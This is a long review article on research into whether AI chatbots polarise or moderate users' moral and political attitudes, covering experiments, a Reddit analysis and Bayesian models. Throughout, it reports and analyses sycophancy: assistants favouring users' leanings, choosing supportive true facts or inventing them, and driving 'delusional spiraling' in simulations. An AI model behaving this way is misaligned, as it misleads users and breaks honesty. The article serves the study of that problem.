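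A list may have worked well here because the number of common arguments about immigration is limited. Conspiracy believers had their own reasons, which nobody could have listed beforehand. In the antisemitism experiment, 60 per cent of the claims supporting one theory each came from only one participant. Answering people who hold a moral view for unusual reasons may also require a conversation to learn those reasons.

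### Do some people dig in?

People often worry that arguing with someone will backfire and make their views more extreme. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this. In the study, 336 Americans rated how much the country should spend on defence, on an eight-point scale, before and after talking with one of three chatbots. One chatbot argued for lower spending and another for higher spending, both by appealing to careful use of public money. The third stayed neutral.

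The researchers conclude that people often entrenched themselves when a chatbot argued against their values. They say that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that wanted cuts, and that over half of liberals resisted the one that wanted increases. Those figures look different beside the results for the neutral chatbot:

| Participants | What the chatbot argued for | Moved its way | Moved the other way | Moved its way after the neutral chatbot | Moved the other way after the neutral chatbot |
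|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Lower spending | 23% | 34% | 17% | 26% |
| Conservatives | Higher spending | 48% | 12% | 26% | 17% |
| Liberals | Lower spending | 35% | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| Liberals | Higher spending | 37% | 11% | 13% | 13% |

Of the 35 conservatives given the argument for cuts, 12 (34 per cent) moved away from it. With the neutral chatbot, 9 out of 35 moved in that direction, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. Liberals did not become more entrenched either. Most of the liberals counted as resisting had given the same answer twice, and the share who moved against the chatbot was no higher than with the neutral one.

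The argument for higher spending worked about as well on liberals as on conservatives. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it raised the share who moved towards higher spending by 24 percentage points among liberals and 23 among conservatives. Conservatives do seem to have been harder to move towards cuts, but that doesn't mean they became more extreme. The 15 conservatives whose views did not change had all started at 6 or above on the eight-point scale.

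The experiment also provides less evidence about values than its title suggests, because both persuasive chatbots relied on the same value, fiscal restraint, and differed in what they asked for. To test whether people accept disagreement more readily from a source that shares their values, the chatbots would have to argue for the same conclusion from different values.

Wise and colleagues call their study exploratory and note that large replications have rarely found backfire effects. The other evidence also suggests that backfire is uncommon. The AI's arguments had a smaller effect on the most committed conspiracy believers but did not backfire. Velez and Liu saw clear polarization only when the opposing arguments were vitriolic.

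### Correcting a fact and changing a moral attitude

A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, while a moral attitude usually combines factual claims with a judgement about what matters. Suppose Maria supports the death penalty because she thinks it deters murder, and Paul supports it because he thinks murderers deserve to die. Good evidence that executions deter nobody should weaken Maria's support, but Paul can accept that evidence and keep his position because his support doesn't depend on deterrence.

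Maria might keep her moral view too, because people often have more than one reason for holding one. If half of her support came from a belief about what people deserve that she hadn't mentioned, removing the other half would leave her a moderate supporter rather than an opponent.

The antisemitism experiment provides a rough test of how much correcting a false belief changes a related attitude. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how favourably they saw Jews. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 13 points, but favourability did not change detectably overall. However, many participants had little hostility to begin with. Among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7 points compared with the control group, roughly half the size of the fall in belief. So correcting a false belief did reduce prejudice in the people who had it. It is uncertain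 whether the improvement lasted, because a direct comparison of the groups a month later found no significant difference in this attitude.

Beliefs outside conspiracy theories also moved less. Boissin and colleagues included 449 people who held some other claim that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. Their confidence in it fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. Political positions seem even harder to move. Hruschka and Appel found an effect of about 3 per cent of the whole scale, while the original conspiracy experiments found 12 to 17 per cent. Values may be part of the reason. But Hruschka and Appel also used a smaller model, and there is decisive evidence against most conspiracy theories but not against a position on gun regulation.

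Rand told Nieman Lab about a follow-up in which GPT-4 explained structural racism to Republicans. He said it worked nearly as well as the conspiracy conversations. The topic lies somewhere between fact and value. People who come to accept that institutions disadvantage black Americans have changed a factual belief, but they could still disagree about what people owe each other as a result.

An AI can also appeal to sympathy instead of facts. In deep canvassing, a campaigner has a long, personal conversation with a voter and encourages them to imagine another person's situation. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI do this in an experiment with 1,108 American adults, including a control group that discussed smartphones. Prejudice fell by 0.12 standard deviations, and support for policies favourable to immigrants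 rose by a reported 0.14. The original conspiracy experiments reported effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because those experiments admitted only believers, whose initial ratings varied less, but the effect on prejudice is still small.

Chatbots can also change people's value premises. In a study by Lyu and colleagues, chatbots argued for moral principles and shifted people's commitment to them by large amounts. Two weeks later, the increase in deontological inclination had partly faded, while the decline in the utilitarian shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Those conversations took far longer than the roughly eight minutes people spent discussing a conspiracy theory.

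People may also accept moral counterarguments without resenting them. In the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found the chatbot that disputed their moral judgments as likeable and convincing as the one that avoided moral topics. The researchers infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, although nobody asked them directly. In the Michigan study, by contrast, disagreement did not significantly lower people's confidence in their moral judgments. Both experiments used dilemmas that the researchers supplied, so neither shows how Paul would respond to an AI that told him murderers do not deserve to die.

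## What do ordinary assistants do to their users' views?

Most people who ask an AI for advice don't tell it to argue with them or take their side. In Rathje's first experiment, a chatbot without such instructions did not significantly change how extreme people's views on gun control were. Conlon and Schwardmann tried an ordinary assistant on a much wider range of questions. It brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, even though it mostly gave them arguments for whatever they already favoured.

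### Thirty decisions

In March 2026, researchers had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. The set came from an earlier study, so the researchers could not pick tasks to suit a particular result. Some tasks had a right answer, such as forecasting a company's earnings from a formula. Others depended on what the person wanted, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, or how many dull counting jobs to do at 25 cents each.

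Each decision had four steps:

1. Participants read the problem and said which of two ways they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".
2. The researchers randomly assigned the decision to one of three conditions: no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with a more sycophantic version of it. Every participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks.
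3. Those with a chat sent an opening message that described the problem and their leaning, then talked with the assistant for up to four minutes.
4. They made their final choice and said how sure they were of it.

The researchers collected about 10,000 conversations, half with GPT-4o and half with the newer GPT-5.2. They gave the more sycophantic version of the assistant the same instructions as the other version, but also told it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

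To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up, and had another AI model record which ones the assistant mentioned. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations the ordinary assistant raised supported the user's leaning. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026. All favoured the user's side, but nearly three quarters did so less than the assistant in the experiment. The experiment therefore probably doesn't understate how sycophantic commercial assistants are, at least in their first reply to questions like these.

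### Closer choices

Without a chat, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After a chat with the ordinary assistant, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. Both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was at least marginally significant in 10 of those. The only task with a comparably significant widening asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

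| Compared with no chat | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations supporting the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two sides' choices | 0.22 SD narrower | No detectable change |
| Gap between the two sides' confidence that the higher answer is right | Slightly narrower at most | 0.12 SD wider |

The more sycophantic version removed nearly all of the convergence, so sycophancy did affect users, but it did not make their choices diverge.

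The 0.22 figure probably overstates how much the ordinary assistant changed people's minds, because three of the tasks were yes-or-no choices. Someone who leans towards "yes" can only stay there or switch, so anything that makes people's choices less predictable will bring the two sides closer together. When the researchers replaced those three choices with ratings of how sure people were that one option was right, the convergence fell to about 0.13 standard deviations, which was still clearly different from zero.

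### Moral decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann classed eight of the tasks as moral because they involved other people's interests or the good of society. In the dictator game, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would probably double on the way. In another task, they chose how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser, when there was a one in four chance that a coin flip had decided the contest. In others, they decided whether to contribute to a shared fund, whether to cooperate with an anonymous partner, or whether a financial adviser should hide the poor quality of an investment from a customer.

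The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in the moral tasks and by 0.16 in the rest. (These figures use the ratings for yes-or-no tasks.) The difference between the two could easily be chance, so the researchers report that moral tasks did not differ from others. But the estimate for moral tasks is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero, since it is compatible with anything from a narrowing of about 0.21 to a widening of about 0.07. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that ordinary assistants push people far apart on moral decisions, but only weak evidence that they bring them together.

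In the moral tasks, the more sycophantic version moved people who had leaned towards the higher option 0.14 standard deviations further in that direction, an effect that the overall gap does not show. In six of the eight tasks, the higher option was the more generous, cooperative or honest one. People who had leaned the other way also moved slightly towards the higher option, though not by a statistically significant amount, so the gap did not reliably widen. The first group's shift is one of many subgroup results and needs to be replicated.

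These tasks are also quite different from questions about moral attitudes, such as opposition to abortion, and Conlon and Schwardmann say sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity.

### When confidence hardens and choices stay put

After each choice on a sliding scale, participants also said how sure they were that the right answer lay on one side of a threshold. In the dictator game, for example, they said how likely it was that the right amount to send was above $1.50. In their main discussion of this measure, Conlon and Schwardmann report only that the ordinary assistant did not drive the two sides' confidence apart. Their appendix also gives results for the more sycophantic version, which widened the gap in confidence by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. Without a chat the gap was 0.80, so it grew by about 15 per cent. (The appendix labels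 the measure ambiguously, but the numbers make sense only if it records everyone's confidence in the same option.)

A sycophantic assistant can make people more confident in opposing views without moving their choices further apart. Suppose Nina's best guess is that she should send $2, and Tom's is that he should send $1. If each is uncertain by about a dollar either way (a standard deviation of $1 on a bell curve), Nina should be 69 per cent sure that the right amount is above $1.50, and Tom should be 69 per cent sure that it is below. Each then talks with an assistant that praises their reasoning. Their best guesses stay the same, but their uncertainty shrinks to 60 cents. Nina should now be 80 per cent sure that the right amount is above $1.50, and Tom 80 per cent sure that it is below.

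| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nina sends | $2 | $2 |
| Tom sends | $1 | $1 |
| Nina's confidence that the right amount is above $1.50 | 69% | 80% |
| Tom's confidence that the right amount is above $1.50 | 31% | 20% |

Their choices are still a dollar apart, but the gap in their confidence has grown from 38 points to 60. The change in the experiment followed the same pattern but was much smaller.

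This partly reconciles the experiment with Rathje's. In both, an AI instructed to support people made them surer they were right. Rathje's agreeing AI also moved their positions, and one reason may be that the two experiments measured positions differently. A point on an agreement scale has no fixed meaning, so someone who feels surer that gun control is right may answer 78 instead of 70 without having changed her mind about any law. A decision to send $2 is less ambiguous, and it costs real money. If this is correct, some of the extremity that researchers find in attitude ratings reflects greater certainty rather than a change in position.

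Other reasons are possible. The more sycophantic assistant still raised opposing considerations about a quarter of the time, and may have been milder than Rathje's agreeing AI. The researchers had also told the sycophantic assistant to build confidence, so it is unsurprising that confidence was what changed.

The ordinary assistant did not reliably widen either gap. It did make people more confident that their exact choice was the best one for them, even as the two sides' choices moved closer together. The more sycophantic version raised this confidence further in tasks without a right answer. People who leave a conversation more confident in their choice may be harder to persuade in the next one, but the experiment can't show this because participants went straight on to a different decision.

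### Why a slanted assistant brought people together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant brought people together mainly by giving them information. In tasks with a right answer, people who had talked with the ordinary assistant made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. If one person's estimate of a tax bill is too high and another's is too low, the two estimates will usually get closer together as they become more accurate.

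Most of the tasks had no right answer, so the researchers also looked at what the assistant had said. Convergence was greater when the assistant stated more checkable facts, and smaller when a larger share of its considerations supported the user. That share predicted convergence better than how much the assistant agreed with or flattered the user. In Rathje's third experiment, facts also had more influence than validation.

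Two conversations about the shared fund show how the versions could differ. Three people each had $3 to keep or contribute, and the fund grew by a fifth before they split it equally. One participant was inclined to contribute little. The ordinary assistant pointed out that everyone would end up with less if all three held back, suggested a moderate contribution as a compromise, and calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant, also inclined to contribute little, told the more sycophantic version that people had been ungenerous in the past. It replied that this experience was a valuable guide, and the participant contributed nothing.

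This is puzzling because the ordinary assistant's information was slanted too. If people just counted arguments, as in the example of the four friends, hearing six for their own side and four for the other should push them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann favor the explanation that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Persuasive arguments theory would predict instead that the four opposing arguments count for more because people are less likely to have thought of them. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this, as supporting considerations were at least as strongly related to the outcome as opposing ones.

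Their test does not rule out the first answer, though, because what an assistant says depends partly on what the user says. A participant who announces that she has made up her mind will probably hear more support, and would probably have stuck to her choice anyway. That would make supporting considerations look more influential than they were. Only the version of the assistant was randomly assigned, and the versions differed in several ways. The more sycophantic one agreed more but also gave fewer facts.

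Users' views did not converge more in longer conversations or in those where the assistant asked more questions. These results give little support to the idea that a chat simply gives people time to reconsider.

### What experts expected

Before publishing their results, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the outcome. About 85 per cent correctly expected the ordinary assistant to be sycophantic, but 82 per cent predicted that such an assistant would push the two sides further apart. Only 10 per cent expected at least as much convergence as the experiment produced.

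Most of the experts who predicted convergence made forecasts implying that sycophancy would backfire, perhaps because users would notice the flattery and rethink their position. But the more sycophantic version produced less convergence, not more. Only 2.4 per cent of the experts predicted both results correctly. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged people to predict divergence. Even so, many experts seem to have judged the assistant's effect from its manner. For moral tasks, those who made detailed forecasts expected the gap to grow by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which is more than the experiment's margin of error allows.

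### Opinions on public policy

Most of these decisions were unfamiliar and unrelated to politics. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used policy opinions to test whether chatting with an ordinary assistant changes people's views in the same way as the balanced, moderated discussions of a deliberative poll. It found no sign that the assistants brought Democrats' and Republicans' opinions closer together.

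The study included 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from four earlier polls, covering taxes, benefits, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. Participants rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, discussed the topic for about ten minutes with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and then rated the proposals again. The models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. A control group talked with the same models about travel.

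The proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats. The control group showed no such pattern, so the change came from discussing the topic. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistants influenced people in a broadly desirable way.

But two processes can have the same effect on average opinion and opposite effects on disagreement. Suppose supporters of a proposal start at 7 and opponents at 3:

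| Invented outcome | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| After a deliberative poll | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| After a chat | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 5 |

The results differed in this direction. The standard deviation of people's opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points after the chats, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change detectably after the chats.

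Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the contrast, since an AI is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this. The polls also gave people balanced reading material and put them in a room with fellow citizens, whereas a chatbot user mostly learns about what she thinks to ask.

The spread of answers can also grow without opposing camps moving apart. If two people with no opinion on hydrogen fuel learn about it, and one moves from 5 to 7 while the other moves from 5 to 3, the spread increases although neither belonged to a camp. Party is also only a rough guide to where someone starts on a given proposal. To repeat Conlon and Schwardmann's test, researchers would need to divide people by their first answer and compare both sides with the control group. The result for the parties therefore doesn't contradict their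 finding, but it suggests that convergence on small economic decisions may not carry over to politics.

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines by having 1,147 people in the UK use one or the other to research topics such as immigration and climate change. Afterwards, both groups agreed somewhat more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, to about the same extent. In further experiments with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to support users' existing beliefs made no detectable difference to what they believed.

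Luettgau and colleagues also report no difference in "extremism", but they measured it by counting how often people crossed from one side of the scale to the other. By that measure, a person who moves from mild to total opposition to immigration has not changed. They also placed the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale at 3.5 instead of 4. Their experiments are useful evidence about what people learn from assistants, but not about how extreme their attitudes become.

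### Simulated partisans

In a more optimistic analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026), Burn-Murdoch concluded that all the main chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. Partisans on both sides became more moderate on average, even when the chatbot knew their political leanings.

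No people took part in these conversations. According to the news site Hvylya, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users, half of which had no background information. In UnHerd (2026), the writer James Rosen-Birch explained that the users were themselves language models, and that Burn-Murdoch had calculated how far they moved instead of observing it. He took a weighted average of the user's first opinion and the chatbot's reply, with 80 per cent of the weight on the opinion and 20 per cent on the reply:

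New position = 0.8 × user's first position + 0.2 × position of the chatbot's reply

If this description is right, users always become more moderate under the formula when a chatbot's replies are less extreme than their own views. For example, if two partisans start at 90 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, a chatbot that replies to both at 50 moves them to 82 and 18. If a sycophantic chatbot instead replies to the first at 70 and the second at 30, they move to 86 and 14, so the gap between them still shrinks from 80 points to 72. They would diverge only if the chatbot's replies were more extreme than their views.

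Rosen-Birch also objects that the research Burn-Murdoch cites for the 20 per cent figure tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and did not support a shift of that size for ordinary chatbots. A fixed weight also assumes that everyone is equally open to persuasion and that nobody reacts by moving away from the chatbot's view.

The analysis is still evidence about what chatbots write, though not about how people respond. If chatbots' replies to hardliners are closer to the centre than the hardliners are, even an assistant that knows a user's politics is often less one-sided than the user. Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with real people is less encouraging, because the partisan gap did not shrink. The six models they tested, which included versions of all four that Burn-Murdoch names, also had similar effects on opinions, with no sign that one pulled people to the right and the others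 to the left. The topics and model versions differed from Burn-Murdoch's, so the experiment isn't a direct test of his results.

### Reddit after ChatGPT

Experiments with volunteers can miss effects that appear when millions of people use an assistant as they like. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They analysed nearly 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and from the same months a year earlier. The earlier year served as a control for seasonal changes in political talk.

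Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how often its phrases appeared in 2021 congressional speeches by Democrats and Republicans. "Gun violence" counts as a Democratic phrase and "gas prices" as a Republican one. After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning commenters moved about 0.003 points further left, and those by conservative-leaning commenters about 0.003 points further right, than expected from the earlier year. Most comments score close to zero, so by the researchers' calculation this shift would take a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Over the same period, comments on both sides became slightly less hostile and less toxic.

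The shift to the extremes was largest among people who rarely commented. Their comments also became longer and more like machine-written text, which suggests that some wrote them with ChatGPT. Replies that looked AI-assisted tended to adopt the position of the post they were answering. This made replies to political allies more partisan and replies to opponents more conciliatory. The researchers conclude that, because most exchanges are between allies, the overall effect was to move the two sides' comments apart.

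If a conservative pastes a liberal's post into ChatGPT and asks for a reply, the assistant may side with the liberal. This sycophancy differs from the kind in the experiments because the assistant agrees with the post's author rather than its own user.

A person's comments can become more partisan without her views changing. Suppose a liberal's Reddit comments about gun laws move to the left in January 2023. Discussing the subject with ChatGPT may have persuaded her to take a stronger view. Or she may hold the same view she held in November, but have used ChatGPT to write a longer comment than she would have bothered to write herself. The text would look the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern what people posted and do not show that anybody's beliefs changed.

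The method of scoring comments adds to the problem. ChatGPT writes more formally than most people do on Reddit, and politicians' speeches are formal too. Someone who would have typed "people keep getting shot" might, with ChatGPT's help, post a paragraph about "gun violence" instead. That comment would score as more liberal although it takes the same position. Nobody has checked how much of the shift this explains.

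It is also uncertain which comments involved AI. The researchers used software to estimate the probability that a person wrote each comment, and classed the lowest-scoring 30 per cent as AI-assisted. The average comment received a probability of only 29 per cent, even though ChatGPT did not exist for three quarters of the period they studied, so the software must have misclassified a great many human comments as machine-written. Changes in its scores over time may still be informative, but the comparison between AI-assisted and human replies is much less reliable.

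The most hopeful finding, that comments classed as human also became less hostile, has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-written comments improved the tone of the whole forum. But some of the "human" comments may have been AI-assisted, and a polite comment doesn't prove that its writer feels warmer towards the other party.

Other events could also have contributed, such as the midterm elections three weeks before the release. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates, including one just after the elections, they found no similar shift to the extremes. This makes the elections a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the assistant persuaded users or wrote their posts for them. To find out, researchers would have to give a random half of the forum's users access to an assistant and ask everyone privately about their views before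 and after.

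## Does the effect build up over many conversations?

Nearly all the experiments described so far tested a single conversation, and most of the shifts in attitudes were small. Rathje's agreeing AI, for example, raised extremity by less than 3 points. But many people talk with an assistant every day, and small shifts could become large if they added up. Several mathematical models show how this could happen, and one shows how users could avoid it. The main experiment on repeated conversations lasted three weeks and found no sign that an agreeing AI made people increasingly certain, although participants did not discuss the same opinion each time.

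### Treating agreement as evidence

Suppose a user is 60 per cent sure that fish feel pain. Her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, she should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of any new evidence. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false.

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

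She tells an assistant what she thinks, and it agrees. If she assumes that it agrees with 60 per cent of true opinions and 40 per cent of false ones, its agreement multiplies her odds by 1.5. That raises them to 2.25, which makes her 69 per cent sure. Over the next few days she raises the subject four more times and counts each agreement in the same way.

| Number of agreements | Her belief if each has a ratio of 1.5 | Her belief if the assistant would have agreed anyway |
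|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 2 | 77% | 60% |
| 3 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 60% |

If the assistant would have agreed with whatever she said, its agreement is equally likely whether or not fish feel pain. The correct likelihood ratio is then 1, and she should still be 60 per cent sure however many conversations they have.

She could go wrong even with an honest assistant. If it gives the same answer each time for the same reasons, she has heard one opinion five times and should stop at 69 per cent. She may make this mistake more easily if the assistant starts each chat afresh, because every answer can feel like a new opinion.

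### Examples that fit the user's guess

An assistant can also mislead people through the examples it chooses, without giving an opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells an assistant about it. An unbiased assistant would reply with examples sampled from the real world, which would lead her to the truth over many rounds. A sycophantic assistant instead gives examples of what she would expect to see if her hypothesis were true.

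In the model, the user updates by Bayes' rule and has no bias in favour of her own ideas. Her only mistake is believing that the examples are unbiased. She still becomes more and more certain of whatever hypothesis she first proposed.

The average belief across many users, however, does not change. Imagine 100 people who are each 60 per cent sure of a claim. In the model, people state a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, so about 60 will tell the assistant that the claim is true and about 40 that it is false. After enough rounds, about 60 people will be almost certain that it is true and about 40 almost certain that it is false. The average belief is still about 60 per cent, but people who all started with the same mild view now strongly disagree.

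Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. They rated how likely each guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. Many people's first guess in such puzzles is too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two".

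| Sequences the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about which to give | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot without instructions had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version was told to praise participants' thinking but was not told how to choose sequences, and 11.8 per cent of the people who used it found the right rule. So an encouraging manner does not seem to have been the main obstacle to finding the rule, which fits Rathje's finding that one-sided facts mattered more than validation.

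The experiment is better evidence that people need counterexamples than that agreement inflates confidence. Confidence ended about 62 points higher with the uninstructed chatbot than with random sequences, but nearly all of that difference arose because confidence fell in the random group. Someone who thinks the numbers must go up by two has to give up that guess after seeing 14, 4, 20. Sequences that fitted people's guesses raised confidence by only 5 to 10 points over two more examples. Three rounds are also too few to show whether confidence would have kept rising.

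### Misleading people with true facts

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, set out to explain why some people come to believe outlandish things after long conversations with chatbots. A group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. The researchers simulated conversations of 100 rounds about a claim that is either true or false, such as whether vaccines are safe. The simulated user starts out 50 per cent sure, and each round has four steps:

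1. The user voices an opinion. The surer she is of one answer, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In some rounds it picks one at random and reports it honestly. In the others it is sycophantic, and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
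4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99 per cent sure of the false answer. A single fact has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, as in the fish example. A user who starts at 50 per cent sure therefore needs to hear 12 more facts for the false answer than against it to become that sure.

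In the first simulations, users assumed that the chatbot was impartial. When it was, spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was sycophantic, half of all conversations ended in a spiral. In that case the replies carried no information about the truth, so the result depended on which opinion the user happened to voice first.

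Stopping the chatbot from making things up reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report. Suppose the user voices the false answer, and in each round the chatbot has two true facts, each with a 40 per cent chance of supporting her. If it always reports the more supportive one, she will hear support in 64 per cent of rounds (1 − 0.6²). If she takes the reports as a fair sample, she will tend to become surer of the false answer without ever hearing a false statement.

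Warning users also helped. Spirals became much rarer when simulated users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was. But when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, the flattery was so constant that users noticed it and stopped trusting the chatbot. Selected true facts misled these users more often than invented ones did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

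In these results, informed users run only a small risk of becoming sure of a falsehood. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50 per cent and interprets all her evidence correctly can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 case in 99. For the informed users, this limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small rate could affect many people, but the high rates in their simulations came from users who took the chatbot to be impartial. Real users could plausibly make the same assumption, since Rathje's participants rated the agreeing chatbots as unbiased.

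### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann reach a more reassuring conclusion with a model in which users know fairly well how sycophantic their assistant is. For example, suppose Ana and Omar are estimating what percentage of farm animals live in large sheds. Ana guesses 70 and Omar guesses 30. The assistant's honest estimate is 50, but it shifts its answer 10 points towards each user's guess, so it tells Ana 60 and Omar 40.

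If they expect this, both correct for the 10 points and recover the honest estimate of 50. If they then give that estimate a quarter of the weight in their final answer and their own guess the rest, Ana moves to 65 and Omar to 35, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. The other rows of the table show what happens when the assistant shades its answers more, or when the users expect no shading.

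| Actual shading | Shading they expect | Ana's answer | Omar's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 67.5 | 32.5 | 35 |
| 30 | 30 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| 30 | 0 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 45 |

In general, with w as the weight that users give to the assistant:

Change in gap = w × [2 × (actual shading − expected shading) − original gap]

Sycophancy affects users' answers only to the extent that they don't expect it. The unexpected part weakens convergence, and it causes divergence only if it is larger than half the original gap. In the last row, for example, the assistant tells Ana 80, which is more extreme than her own guess.

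The model covers a single conversation, but we can extend it to many. If a flattering AI kept telling Ana 80, and she took each answer as a new, independent estimate, her own answer would approach 80 and go no further, but she would keep becoming more certain.

People who used AI at least weekly behaved roughly as the model predicts for users who know what to expect. Among these frequent users, the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between people with opposing views by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 among less frequent users. Frequent users may have learned to discount flattery. But they also found the assistant more useful, so they may instead have paid more attention to its information. The experiment did not assign how often people used AI, so it can't separate these explanations.

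Each participant made ten decisions in a row, and the effect did not appear to build up over the session. The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations in the first five decisions and 0.24 in the last five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But every decision was about something new, so nobody heard repeated agreement with the same view.

### From facts to moral attitudes

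All three models concern questions with a right answer, such as whether fish feel pain. To apply them to the question of whether eating fish is wrong, we have to assume that users think it also has a right answer, and that they take an AI's agreement as evidence of what that answer is.

The first assumption seems reasonable for many people, since those with strong moral convictions tend to see their position as objectively true. The second is more doubtful. Someone who would accept an assistant's account of a trout's nervous system might not care whether it approves of fishing. People who regard a moral view as a matter of personal conscience may not treat anyone's agreement as evidence for it.

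The models of Batista and Griffiths and of Chandra and colleagues treat belief as a probability, so they predict how certain people become more directly than how extreme their attitudes become. A woman could go from 60 to 92 per cent sure that eating fish is wrong and still consider it a minor wrong.

The models apply more easily to the factual beliefs behind a moral attitude than to the attitude itself. If someone objects to eating fish only because she thinks fish feel pain, an assistant that keeps giving her selected evidence that they do could strengthen her objection.

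### Whether each shift lasts until the next

These models assume that users never forget anything, but the effects of a real conversation may fade before the next one. Kim and colleagues found that nearly all the effects of their partisan chatbots had disappeared after a month. However, the fall in conspiracy beliefs after people argued with an AI lasted at least two months.

Even a modest rate of fading would limit the build-up. Suppose each conversation adds 3 points of extremity, and a fixed share of the total increase fades before the next conversation. The increase then approaches a ceiling:

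Ceiling = points added by each conversation ÷ share that fades between conversations

If each conversation adds 3 points to extremity and none of the increase fades, twelve conversations would add 36 points. If a tenth of the accumulated increase fades before each new conversation, twelve conversations would add about 21 points, and the increase would never exceed 30. If half fades each time, the increase would never exceed 6 points.

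Later conversations may also add less than the first, because an assistant will eventually run out of arguments that are new to someone who asks about the same issue every week. Restating her view each time could still have an effect, but probably a small one, judging by Brauer and colleagues' experiment.

### Three weeks of conversations

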